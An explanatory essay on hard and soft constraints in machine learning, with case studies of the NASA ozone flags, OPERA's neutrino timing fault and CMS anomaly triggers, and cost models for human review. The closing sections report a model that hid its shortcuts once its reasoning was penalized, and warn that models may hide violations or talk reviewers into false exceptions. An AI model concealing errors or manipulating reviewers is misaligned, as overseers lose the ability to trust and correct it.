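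The remedy was to train one network to predict forces both directly and from the energy. The simulation used the fast direct forces at most steps and corrected them with the energy-based forces at every eighth step. The results were nearly indistinguishable from those of a fully energy-conserving simulation, and the run took only about 20% longer than with direct forces alone.

Bigi and colleagues expect some of these failures to lessen with more data and larger networks, because a network that imitates energy-conserving forces more accurately comes closer to conserving energy. They also note that networks can learn some constraints from data more easily than others. Engineers can teach a network rotational symmetry by training it on rotated copies of its examples, but energy conservation is a condition on the derivatives of the forces, so there are no equivalent copies to train on.

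### The Clapeyron equation, hard and soft

The Clapeyron equation is an exact law that relates four properties of a liquid and its vapour:

ΔH = T (V_vapour − V_liquid) dp/dT

where ΔH is the heat needed to vaporize one mole, T the temperature, V the volume of one mole, and p the vapour pressure. Pavšek, Rittig and Mitsos (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Hard- and Soft-Constrained Physics-Informed Molecular Machine Learning*, trained networks on about 102,000 data points for 879 molecules, keeping a fifth of the molecules for testing. Their hard-constrained network predicts three of the properties and calculates the heat from them. The soft-constrained networks predict all four and pay a penalty if the equation doesn't hold, with a weight that is either fixed or adjusted during training by a Lagrangian method.

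| Average over ten training runs | Soft, fixed weight | Soft, adjusted weight | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation of the equation (squared relative mismatch) | 0.0069 | 0.0035 | 0.00000000000001 |
| Error in vapour pressure | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Error in vapour volume | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Error in liquid volume | 0.048 | 0.049 | 0.069 |
| Error in heat of vaporization | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.40 |

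(The errors in the last four rows are on a logarithmic scale, where 0.3 means roughly a factor of two.)

The hard constraint improved consistency by twelve orders of magnitude but did not improve average accuracy. The squared mismatch of 0.0035 means a typical mismatch of about 6%, which Pavšek and colleagues expect will be acceptable for most uses.

Enforcing the law exactly made training less dependable, even though the law was correct. The hard network's large error in heat comes mostly from three of the ten runs, and the other seven did about as well as the soft networks. Training used the logarithm of the heat, which doesn't exist for negative numbers, so the program replaced any negative heat with a tiny positive one. Small changes to the network's weights then didn't change the predicted heat, so a run that started with negative predictions got no signal about how to improve them.

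The heat of vaporization should fall steadily as the temperature rises and reach zero at the critical point, where liquid and vapour become the same. In plots for four example molecules, the hard network followed this pattern more closely than the soft one, an advantage that the average errors don't show. The soft network fitted the measurements in these plots better but sometimes produced a pronounced, unphysical bump.

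### Training on the wrong equation

In *Physics-guided correction for operator learning under model misspecification*, Ma, Boullé and colleagues (2026) deliberately gave networks wrong equations. They compared four networks on each of four simulated problems: one trained on data and the true equation, one on data alone, one on the same kind of data and a wrong equation, and one with a learned correction to the wrong equation. The percentages below are errors relative to the size of the true solution.

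| Problem | Mistake in the equation | True equation | Data only | Wrong equation | Wrong equation, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A substance that diffuses and reacts | Reaction term not multiplied by the concentration | 0.09% | 0.36% | 161% | 0.19% |
| Burgers' equation, a simple model of fluid flow | One term added or left out (three versions) | 0.8% | 2.1% | 6.6% to 14.2% | About 1% |
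| Fluid in a box with a moving lid (horizontal velocity) | Viscosity treated as constant | 0.7% | 1.8% | 22% | 0.8% |
| A compressed elastic beam | Large deformations treated like small ones | 0.05% | 0.42% | 1.2% | 0.21% |

In all four problems, training with the wrong equation gave larger errors than training with no equation. In the first, the error was above 100%, which is the error from answering zero everywhere. The constraint was soft, and the network had correct data, including 100 observations of the solution in each of 1,000 training cases. But those observations did not outweigh the penalty for breaking the equation.

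The correction is a second network that adds a term φ to the wrong equation. In the first problem, the true equation is Du″ − ku = v, where u is the concentration, D and k set the rates of diffusion and reaction, and v is the source of the substance. The wrong equation has −k instead of −ku. The corrected version is

Du″ − k + φ = v

and training adjusts u and φ together. The data determine what u has to be, so φ can absorb the difference between the two equations.

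In these tests, the corrected network had only about half the error of the network trained on data alone, which suggests that the approximate equation still contributed something. This was not guaranteed, because if φ can take any value, it can cancel any violation, and the equation no longer constrains anything. The correction φ was less accurate than the solution, with an error of 19% to 25% for Burgers' equation. It could therefore show engineers roughly where their equation fails, but they would still have to work out the missing physics.

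### Rules written by language models

A learned correction can't help if a hard constraint rules out the right answer. In *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors*, Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three language models to turn written descriptions of 18 tasks into logical formulas. They then built each formula into a classifier that gives zero probability to any combination of labels that violates the formula.

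In 13 of the 54 attempts, the model wrote no usable formula or the run failed. The other 41 attempts produced formulas, 37 of which permitted exactly the right combinations. Two permitted 1.75 times as many combinations as they should have, but this lowered F1, an accuracy score from 0 to 1, by at most 0.03.

The strictest formula, written by the small model Qwen3-8B, permitted only 2% of the valid combinations. A classifier using it had an F1 of 0.70, compared with 0.81 for one using the experts' formula. Part of that gap may be chance, because the other two models wrote correct formulas for the same task and classifiers using those formulas scored 0.04 and 0.05 below the one using the experts' formula. The strictness may therefore account for only a little over half of the gap.

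Loose formulas did little harm because a classifier can learn from its training data to avoid the invalid combinations that the formulas permit. Bortolotti and colleagues claim this only for test data that resemble the training data, since the classifier may not have learned what to avoid in other data.

### Symmetries that nearly hold

A network has exact rotational symmetry if rotating its input always rotates its output in the same way. Many physical systems have this symmetry only approximately. Manolache, Chamon and Niepert (2025), in *Learning (Approximately) Equivariant Networks via Constrained Optimization*, built each layer of a network from two parts,

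symmetric part + γ × unrestricted part

where γ is a number that training can adjust. They started with γ = 1 and imposed the constraint γ = 0 through a Lagrange multiplier for each layer. If the data have the symmetry, γ should shrink to zero. If they don't, γ may keep oscillating, or it may settle while the multiplier stays large. Manolache and colleagues treat either pattern as evidence that the data don't fully obey the symmetry.

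They then use the multiplier to decide how far to relax the constraint. Each layer gets an allowance u, proportional to its multiplier, and γ can lie anywhere between −u and u. In the one-number problem, every observation is 1 but the engineers require 0. With a strict constraint, the output is 0 and the multiplier is 2. If the allowance equals the multiplier and the two adjust together, both settle at 2/3, and so does the output, which puts it between the required 0 and the observed 1.

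In predicting the recorded movement of a person running, a strictly symmetric network had an error of 35.3, compared with 23.8 for a network with a relaxed symmetry constraint. For walking, the errors were 8.5 and 7.4. Gravity plausibly explains why the symmetry failed, since a runner turned on his side would move differently.

An improvement after relaxing a constraint doesn't prove that the constraint is false. A correct constraint can make training harder, and loosening it for a while can help the network find a better solution. Manolache and colleagues also simulated interacting particles that obey the symmetry exactly. Starting with a loose constraint and tightening it to exact symmetry by the end of training reduced the error from 0.0056 to 0.0038. A network trained this way on 5,000 examples did slightly better than an ordinary symmetric network trained on 9,000.

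Putting the constraint back helps distinguish the two explanations. For the particles, the improvement remained when the researchers restored exact symmetry, so the symmetry had only been an obstacle during training. When they did the same for the runner, the error returned to 35.3, which suggests that the symmetry itself was wrong for those data.

In *Recurrent Equivariant Constraint Modulation*, Pertigkiozoglou, Petrache and colleagues (2026) object that this method still requires engineers to choose, indirectly, how much symmetry they want. The one-number problem supports them, because its relaxed solution is the same as the one from adding a penalty of y²/2 to the loss. Someone has in effect chosen a weight, and under an averaged loss more data won't change the result. Their own method compares a learned function of the data with the same function of rotated data. If the data are symmetric,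 the difference averages to zero and the layer becomes exactly symmetric. Otherwise, the layer may keep some freedom, up to a limit set by how asymmetric the data are.

One experiment compared a strictly symmetric network with a relaxed one on recognizing three-dimensional shapes. When all the shapes had a standard orientation, the strict network classified 68% correctly and the relaxed one 90%. Orientation is a useful clue if every chair is upright, and the strict network can't use it. But the relaxed network also did better on randomly rotated shapes, at 80% against 68%, so easier training probably explains part of the gain.

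### A false symmetry that still helped

*Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (Wang, 2026) reports a result that seems to point the other way. Wang trained two networks to predict how simulated clouds of points would move, using only orientations within a 90-degree range. One network had exact rotational symmetry built in, and the other was larger and lacked it. Wang then broke the symmetry of the simulated world by adding a motion along one fixed direction, which the symmetric network could not represent.

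He tried five strengths of this extra motion, including zero, each with five amounts of training data. On clouds in all orientations, the symmetric network had the lower error in all 25 settings, though one was nearly a tie. In the table, a network that predicted no change would have an error of 1.

| Setting, with 512 training examples | Symmetric network | Unrestricted network |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry holds exactly | 0.44 | 2.25 |
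| Symmetry strongly broken | 0.84 | 0.94 |

In Wang's experiments, the advantage was large when the symmetry held. It was small when the symmetry was badly broken, and neither network then did much better than predicting no change. None of the 25 differences was statistically significant on its own, and they aren't independent confirmations because they all come from one kind of simulated world and the same two network designs.

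In this experiment, the unrestricted network outperformed the symmetric network within the training range at every strength and every amount of data. With enough examples, it could also catch up outside that range. In a separate test with exact symmetry, training the unrestricted network on rotated copies covering all orientations eventually brought its error below the symmetric network's. The built-in symmetry therefore mainly made up for examples the unrestricted network had not seen.

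### What separates the cases?

The amount of data matters because a correct constraint has less to contribute as the data accumulate. Otchere and Shields (2026), in *Effective Dimensionality as an Operator Invariant for Physics-Preserving Constraint Adaptation*, derive an approximate formula for a network's expected squared error on new observations:

κ(1 + d/N)

where κ is the variance of the noise, N is the number of observations, and d measures how many independent ways the network can still vary under the constraint. Without the constraint, a larger number r replaces d. Suppose κ is 1 and a constraint reduces this number from 100 to 10. With 1,000 observations, the expected error falls from 1.1 to 1.01. With 100,000, it falls only from 1.001 to 1.0001.

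A wrong constraint also adds an error that more data don't remove. If this adds B to the squared error, the constraint helps only while

B < κ(r − d)/N

In the example, a constraint that shifts predictions by 0.3 has B = 0.09, so it helps with fewer than 1,000 observations and does harm with more. A constraint that shifts them by 0.03 helps with up to 100,000 observations. This is only a rough guide, but it explains how a slightly wrong constraint can help a team with little data and harm one with a lot.

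The size of the error seems to matter in the experiments too. The elastic beam equation did the least damage of the wrong equations Ma and colleagues tested, and it is a good approximation when the beam bends only slightly.

How much a constraint determines may also matter. A differential equation with its initial and boundary conditions usually determines the whole solution, so a mistake in the equation can affect every output. A symmetry determines only how the answers for different orientations are related. Wang's symmetric network could still learn the part of the motion that obeyed the symmetry.

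The formula assumes that the test cases resemble the training cases, as they did in Ma and colleagues' experiments. Wang's network, however, had to handle orientations that were absent from its training data. In such cases, an unrestricted network can be so unreliable that even one with a false constraint does better. Ma and colleagues did not test wrong equations outside the training range, so we can't conclude that one would help there.

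### From small scientific networks to general-purpose models

None of these experiments trained a general-purpose AI model under a physical constraint. In the study by Bortolotti and colleagues, language models wrote the rules, but the rules constrained smaller classifiers. Wang's two networks had about 17,000 and 125,000 parameters, far fewer than a modern language model has.

A hard constraint can exclude a correct answer from a large model just as it does from a small one, but the measured benefits and losses are less likely to carry over to large models. A general-purpose model trains on much more varied data, so a correct constraint may add less. Bigi and colleagues see signs of this in chemistry, where large networks without built-in rotational symmetry now do well. Energy conservation has been harder to learn, and ORB's broad training did not prevent it from overheating the water.

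General-purpose models also make constraints harder to apply. A force network outputs numbers in known units for a known set of atoms. If a language model describes a chemical plant in words, a program has to extract the quantities and decide whether they belong to a closed system before it can check a conservation law. It can get either step wrong even if the law is true. Bortolotti and colleagues made the translation easier by giving their language models a complete list of the variables, but the models' formulas still had an average F1 for permitting the right combinations of only 0.46 with detailed task descriptions and 0.33 with brief ones, across all models and formats tested.

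## Should a violation be forbidden or sent to a person for review?

Whether to forbid a violation or send it to a person for review depends on how likely it is that the output is right and the constraint wrong, how valuable that discovery would be, and how much time and money a review takes. Scientists have long faced this choice, because their instruments produce far more readings than people can check and occasionally produce one that should be impossible.

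### The ozone readings that NASA flagged

From 1978, an instrument on NASA's Nimbus-7 satellite measured the ozone layer tens of millions of times a year. According to a popular but mostly wrong story, it detected the ozone hole over Antarctica before anyone else, but NASA's software discarded the low readings as errors and a British team made the discovery from the ground. If the story were true, it would be a clear example of the harm a hard constraint can do.

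The statistician Friedrich Pukelsheim kept hearing at conferences that NASA's software had thrown out the low ozone readings, so he wrote to NASA. *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Pukelsheim, 1990) printed the reply from Richard McPeters, who headed the team that processed the readings. McPeters wrote that in NASA's software "data are never just thrown out". The software flagged any reading below 180 Dobson units as possibly wrong, because nobody had reliably measured so little ozone before 1983. (One Dobson unit is a layer of pure ozone a hundredth of a millimetre thick.) McPeters traced the myth to a colleague who had given a wrong answer on a television programme.

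There was also a technical reason for flagging low readings. The instrument measured ultraviolet light scattered back from the atmosphere, and the program had to assume how ozone varies with height to convert this into a total. Bhartia and McPeters (2018), in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, explain that the program used 21 standard profiles covering totals from 200 to 650 units. It could not reliably process readings far outside that range, so the flag reflected this limit as well as a belief about ozone.

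NASA was running about nine months behind, so it didn't process the readings for October 1983 until the middle of 1984. The number of flags over Antarctica then jumped. Bhartia and McPeters write that the team found the problem within hours and analysed it within days. The team first suspected the satellite, which was years past its design life, but soon ruled this out. They then compared its readings with those from a ground station at the South Pole, which had reported 300 units where the satellite had found fewer than 180.

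The station's readings were wrong because its staff had taken them at the wrong wavelengths. NASA's scientists didn't know this, and they waited to report their findings until the station's readings for October 1984 agreed with the satellite's. That December they submitted a summary to a conference planned for the following August.

*Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction* (Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin) came out first, in May 1985. It reported that spring ozone had fallen considerably in Antarctica, although models based on conditions at 30 degrees north had predicted only small changes for at least a decade. The readings came from Halley, a British station that did not send its data to the archive NASA used. Shanklin had written to NASA in October 1983 to ask whether satellites could confirm the low values, but his letter went to a centre that didn't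 run the satellite instruments.

NASA lost time to a backlog, a faulty ground check and poor communication, but the flags preserved the evidence. Once the team believed the readings, they extended the standard profiles below 200 units and produced maps that later work has largely confirmed. If the software had raised every low reading to 180, as a projection layer would, the maps could not have shown how deep the hole was.

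Farman was less impressed, and recalled in an oral history, which a reader quotes on the climate science site RealClimate, that the software had flagged about 70% of the October readings but nobody was told. He did not work at NASA, and the conference summary shows that NASA's scientists knew about the low readings months before his paper appeared. He was still right in general that a flag does nothing unless somebody looks at it.

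Farman's own group relied on human judgement, but people can also discard good data. In the American Institute of Physics' *Interview of Joseph Farman* (1999), he describes checking a suspicious spring reading against the stratosphere's temperature, which usually changed with the ozone, and then against the observers' notebooks. If the group still had doubts, they generally rejected the reading.

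### Neutrinos that seemed to outrun light

In September 2011, physicists on the OPERA experiment announced that they had apparently measured particles travelling faster than light, which relativity forbids. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, had sent neutrinos through 730 kilometres of rock to OPERA's detector in Italy. Light would cover that distance in 2.4 milliseconds, and the neutrinos seemed to arrive about 60 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) sooner. CERN's *OPERA experiment reports anomaly in flight time of neutrinos* (2011) put their speed at 20 parts per million above that of light.

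There was already strong evidence against this. In 1987 astronomers saw a star explode about 168,000 light years away. If its neutrinos had been faster than light by the same proportion, they would have arrived more than three years before the light, but they arrived only hours before it. But those neutrinos had far less energy than CERN's, so they did not completely rule out the new result.

OPERA's physicists looked for a mistake for months and found none. They then published the measurement and asked other physicists to examine it, without claiming to have overturned relativity.

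The physicists also repeated the measurement in a different way. CERN's original pulses lasted 10.5 microseconds, so nobody could tell exactly when a particular neutrino had left, and the physicists had to compare the overall timing of thousands of departures and arrivals. That autumn CERN sent pulses only 3 nanoseconds long. OPERA detected about 20 neutrinos from them, and these also seemed too fast. This showed that the statistical comparison had not caused the result, but the new measurement used the same clock as the old one.

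The fault was in the timing system. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2011), which was revised after the investigation, explains that an 8.3-kilometre optical fibre carried a GPS time signal to the underground clock. Physicists had measured the fibre's delay in 2006 and 2007. When they measured it again in December 2011, it was 73 nanoseconds longer, and they eventually traced the difference to a badly connected cable. Too little light was reaching the clock's receiver, so it responded late. This made the clock run behind and record arrival times that were too early for the neutrinos.

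A second fault partly hid the first. One of the clock's components ran fast by 0.124 parts per million, which made neutrinos seem to arrive up to 74 nanoseconds too late, depending on when in the clock's 0.6-second cycle they arrived.

Another detector, LVD, stood about 160 metres from OPERA, and some particles from cosmic rays passed through both. The difference between the arrival times the two detectors recorded jumped by about 73 nanoseconds in August 2008 and dropped back when technicians reconnected the cable in December 2011. The fault therefore affected all the neutrino data OPERA collected from 2009 to 2011.

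In March 2012, physicists at ICARUS, a neighbouring experiment with its own timing system, reported that seven neutrinos from the short pulses had travelled at the speed of light, within the error of the measurement. By June, four experiments agreed. In OPERA's corrected result, the neutrinos arrived 6.5 nanoseconds early, with a statistical uncertainty of 7.4 nanoseconds and a systematic uncertainty of about 8, which is consistent with the speed of light.

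Relativity was right, but the review was still useful because it uncovered a clock that had been wrong for more than three years. If OPERA's software had capped speeds at the speed of light, the results would have looked normal and the cable might have stayed loose.

### Keeping collisions that nobody expected

The Large Hadron Collider at CERN produces collisions 40 million times a second, so physicists have to discard most of the data immediately. An automatic system called a trigger must select which collisions to keep within a few microseconds, and nobody can recover the ones it rejects.

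In CMS, one of the collider's experiments, the first stage of the trigger uses 141 algorithms, each designed to recognize something physicists want to study. Collisions of a kind nobody anticipated may match none of them. Hard constraints have the same weakness, although these algorithms don't constrain what is true.

CMS has therefore added two algorithms, AXOL1TL and CICADA, that look for unusual collisions without specifying what is unusual about them. Vami (2026), in *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment*, explains that physicists train both on ordinary collisions. AXOL1TL is based on a network that learns to compress the description of a collision into a few numbers and then reconstruct it. According to Giacalone (2026), in *Machine learning for trigger, reconstruction and generation*, the version introduced in 2025 scores each collision by

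Σ (xᵢ − xᵢ′)²

where x is the original description and x′ the reconstruction. The network has learned to reconstruct common collisions, so a high score suggests an uncommon one.

The CMS Collaboration's *Unsupervised anomaly detection for real-time data acquisition in the CMS experiment* (2026) reports that the two algorithms selected more than four billion collisions in 2024. Without them, the first stage would have discarded almost 740 million of these. According to Vami, the additional collisions take up less than 1% of the first stage's output.

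Physicists have not yet shown that these collisions contain anything new. They would need to analyse large numbers of them statistically, because a single strange collision proves little. The algorithms also tend to select busy, energetic collisions, which the other algorithms mostly keep anyway. Their scores can shift when conditions in the detector change.

In a separate search of data from 2016 to 2018, CMS physicists used five anomaly detection methods, and none found a significant excess. They had also tested this kind of method on the top quark, a known particle. Without a specified target, the program picked out collisions containing top quarks, and the physicists could work out the particle's properties from them. In simulations, all five methods were more sensitive than a general search but less sensitive than a search designed for a specific particle. This suggests that anomaly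 detection should supplement specific checks rather than replace them.

The collider's physicists also control how many collisions the anomaly algorithms keep by raising or lowering the required score. ATLAS, another experiment at the collider, began cautiously. Giacalone reports that the final stage of its anomaly trigger keeps one collision every ten seconds and the eventual target is ten per second. Engineers who oversee an AI system can likewise start with how many flags people have time to review, and send reviewers the most surprising violations first.

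### How many flags are real?

Suppose an AI system produces a million outputs, 1% of which are errors. For simplicity, suppose also that every error breaks the constraint and that the system correctly reports any real exceptions.

If the constraint is a well-tested law with one real exception among the million cases, the check will flag 10,000 errors and one exception. The chance that any particular flag is the real exception is 1 in 10,001, or about 0.01%.

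If the constraint is a rule of thumb with real exceptions in 5% of cases, the check will flag the same 10,000 errors plus 50,000 exceptions, so 83% of the flags will be exceptions. A flagged violation of the rule of thumb is therefore probably a real exception, while a flagged violation of the law is almost certainly a system error, even if the same system produces identical error messages for both.

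To work out what proportion of flags are real exceptions to an actual constraint, engineers need to know how often the constraint fails in use, but few constraints have measured failure rates. They also need the system's error rate, which changes as the system improves. If only 0.01% of outputs are errors, the check flags 100 errors and one exception to the law, so about 1% of flags are real exceptions. A violation by a more accurate system deserves more attention, so a hard constraint does more harm as the system improves.

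### When is a review worth the cost?

Let p be the chance that a violation is real, V the value of discovering a real one, and C the cost of a review. If engineers simply block the output, they pay nothing and learn nothing. If they review it, they gain pV on average and pay C, so a review is worthwhile when

pV > C

or equivalently when V is greater than C/p. Making a constraint hard amounts to setting p at zero, in which case no discovery would be valuable enough to justify a review.

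| | Law with one exception in a million cases | Rule with exceptions in 5% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Errors flagged | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Real exceptions flagged | 1 | 50,000 |
| Chance that a flag is real | 0.01% | 83% |
| Cost of reviewing every flag at $50 each | $500,050 | $3,000,000 |
| Value per exception at which review pays | About $500,000 | $60 |

A company that uses AI to write engineering reports could reasonably block violations of a fundamental law of physics, such as the conservation of energy, without reviewing each one. A real exception to such a law would be worth far more than $500,000, but even one exception in a million cases is a very generous assumption, and the company itself would gain little from the discovery.

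The calculation changes if the violation could also reveal an unstated condition or a coding mistake, which together caused 43% of the unequal readings in the leaking pipe example. A $50 review would then pay for itself if finding such a fault was worth about $117.

Engineers can review a random sample of the 60,000 violations of the rule of thumb instead of all of them. A sample of 60 would cost $3,000 to review and contain about 50 real exceptions, enough to show that the rule needs rewriting. Sampling is much less useful for the law, because a sample of 60 flags would have only a 0.6% chance of including the single exception.

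Computer scientists have studied a similar decision as abstention, in which a system gives no answer, and deferral, in which it passes the question to a person. In 1970 C. K. Chow showed that a classifier should abstain when the chance that its best answer is wrong exceeds the cost of abstaining divided by the cost of an error. If an error costs $1,000 and a person can settle the question for $50, the system should defer when its chance of being wrong exceeds 5%.

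Chow's rule requires accurate probabilities, which is a problem if the system is confidently wrong. A violated constraint can reveal a possible error even when the system is confident. It can also justify holding an output back temporarily. For example, a patient shouldn't receive a drug dose that breaks a dosing rule while somebody is still checking whether the case is an exception.

### A procedure for reviewing violations

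Reviewers should start by checking the constraint's encoding and scope, because one mistake there can produce thousands of flags. It helps to group flags by constraint, source and date before reading them individually. NASA's scientists could not have studied every odd reading among tens of millions, but they could see that the flags had suddenly multiplied over Antarctica.

Next, an engineer can repeat the result by asking the AI system the same question in different words or by taking the measurement again. This takes little effort and removes random errors, but it doesn't remove errors that recur every time, as OPERA's short pulses showed.

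An independent method should share as little as possible with the original. For an AI system, it could be ordinary software that does the same calculation, a model that another company trained on different data, or a new measurement. ICARUS was a good check on OPERA because it had its own timing system. But the independent method can also be wrong, as the South Pole station was, so a disagreement is a reason to investigate both.

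If these steps don't explain the violation, the reviewers can ask an expert or run an experiment to settle the question. They can also publish the result and ask others to find the mistake, as OPERA's physicists did. Afterwards, somebody should record the cause and correct whatever was wrong, including the constraint if necessary. A violation that nobody can explain should stay on record as unresolved.

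Doing the cheap steps first greatly reduces the cost. If an automatic repeat costs one cent per flag and removes 99% of the errors from the 10,001 flags for the law, 100 errors and the one exception remain. If an independent program then costs $1 per flag and removes 90% of the remaining errors, a person has only 11 flags to review.

| Step | Flags going in | Cost per flag | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
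| Automatic repeat | 10,001 | $0.01 | $100 |
| Independent program | 101 | $1 | $101 |
| Review by a person | 11 | $50 | $550 |

The total is $751 instead of $500,050. The percentages are invented, and the saving would be smaller if the system made the same mistake consistently. The calculation also assumes that neither automatic step removes a real exception, so engineers should test both steps on known exceptions.

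### Can the reviewers cope?

Reviewers get tired, and 10,001 flags at half an hour each would keep one person busy for about two and a half years, with only one real exception among them. People are also bad at spotting things they rarely see. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for a target object in cluttered images similar to airport X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1 image in 100 did. If reviewers missed 30% of real exceptions, the value needed to justify reviewing violations of the law would rise from about $500,000 to about $714,000.

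Automatic steps reduce the number of flags and increase the proportion that are real. Engineers can mix known exceptions into the flags and measure how many the reviewers catch, much as CMS physicists tested their method on the top quark. If reviewers start to miss these exceptions, they need fewer flags or more time.

Reviewers may also be unable to judge a system that knows more than they do. But often they don't have to judge the whole answer, because the violation gives them a narrower question to settle. For example, a reviewer checking a flag about the algorithms that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis could have run the Lean proof and compared its formal statement with the claim, without understanding how the algorithms worked. Somebody who can't follow an AI system's analysis of a chemical plant can still send a technician to read a meter.

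This doesn't work if nobody has a checkable proof or a feasible experiment, so reviewers should then be able to leave the question open. If they must accept or reject an argument they can't follow, their decision may depend mostly on how confident it sounds.

A capable system might also talk reviewers into accepting exceptions that don't exist. Suppose they believe a false explanation 1% of the time. Among the 10,000 errors that break the law, they would accept 100, along with at most one real exception, so at least 99% of the exceptions they accepted would be false. With the rule of thumb, they would also accept 100 errors, but these would be few compared with the 50,000 real exceptions.

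The calculation should also include the harm from accepted errors. If reviewers accept 1% of errors and each accepted error costs $10,000, this adds about $100 to the expected cost of each review. Reviewing violations of the law would then pay only if the real exception was worth at least about $1.5 million.

Establishing an exception to a well-tested law should therefore require an independent measurement or a machine-checked proof, not just one reviewer who finds an explanation convincing. The people who carry out the check should preferably not have read the system's arguments. A persuasive explanation could not have changed the times at which cosmic-ray particles reached the OPERA and LVD detectors. For a rule of thumb with many known exceptions, an expert's judgement will usually be enough.

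### Why a flag should carry no penalty

Lowering a model's score whenever a check flags one of its outputs turns the flag into a soft constraint, and training then favours whatever reduces the number of flags. The model may make fewer mistakes, or it may stop reporting what triggers the check. With the leaking pipe, for example, a model could avoid the penalty by reporting equal flows, and the reviewers would not learn about the leak.

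Google ran into a similar problem. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the reasoning the model wrote before answering. The shortcuts it openly discussed fell by 61%, which looked like an improvement, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

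The run concerned the model's behaviour, not factual constraints, so it doesn't show how often a model would hide a surprising measurement. But in both cases a penalty can act only on what the grader sees, so a model can avoid it by hiding a violation as well as by not committing one.

Engineers can also penalize flags unintentionally, for instance by training the next model only on unflagged outputs. If they choose between two versions of a model by counting flags, they favour the one that flags fewer violations, whether or not it is more accurate.

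Engineers can still teach a model from its mistakes by penalizing an answer once a review has shown it to be wrong. This works reasonably well for the rule of thumb, because most of the flagged answers are right and go unpenalized. It works less well for the law, where 10,000 of the 10,001 flagged answers are wrong. Penalizing only those is almost the same as penalizing every violation, so the model may learn never to report one.

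In such cases the evidence should also reach reviewers by a route that training can't affect. For the pipe, engineers can store the meter readings before the model processes them and run the check on the stored readings too. NASA's scientists could return to the low ozone readings because the software had flagged them without deleting them, and even Farman gave NASA credit for that.
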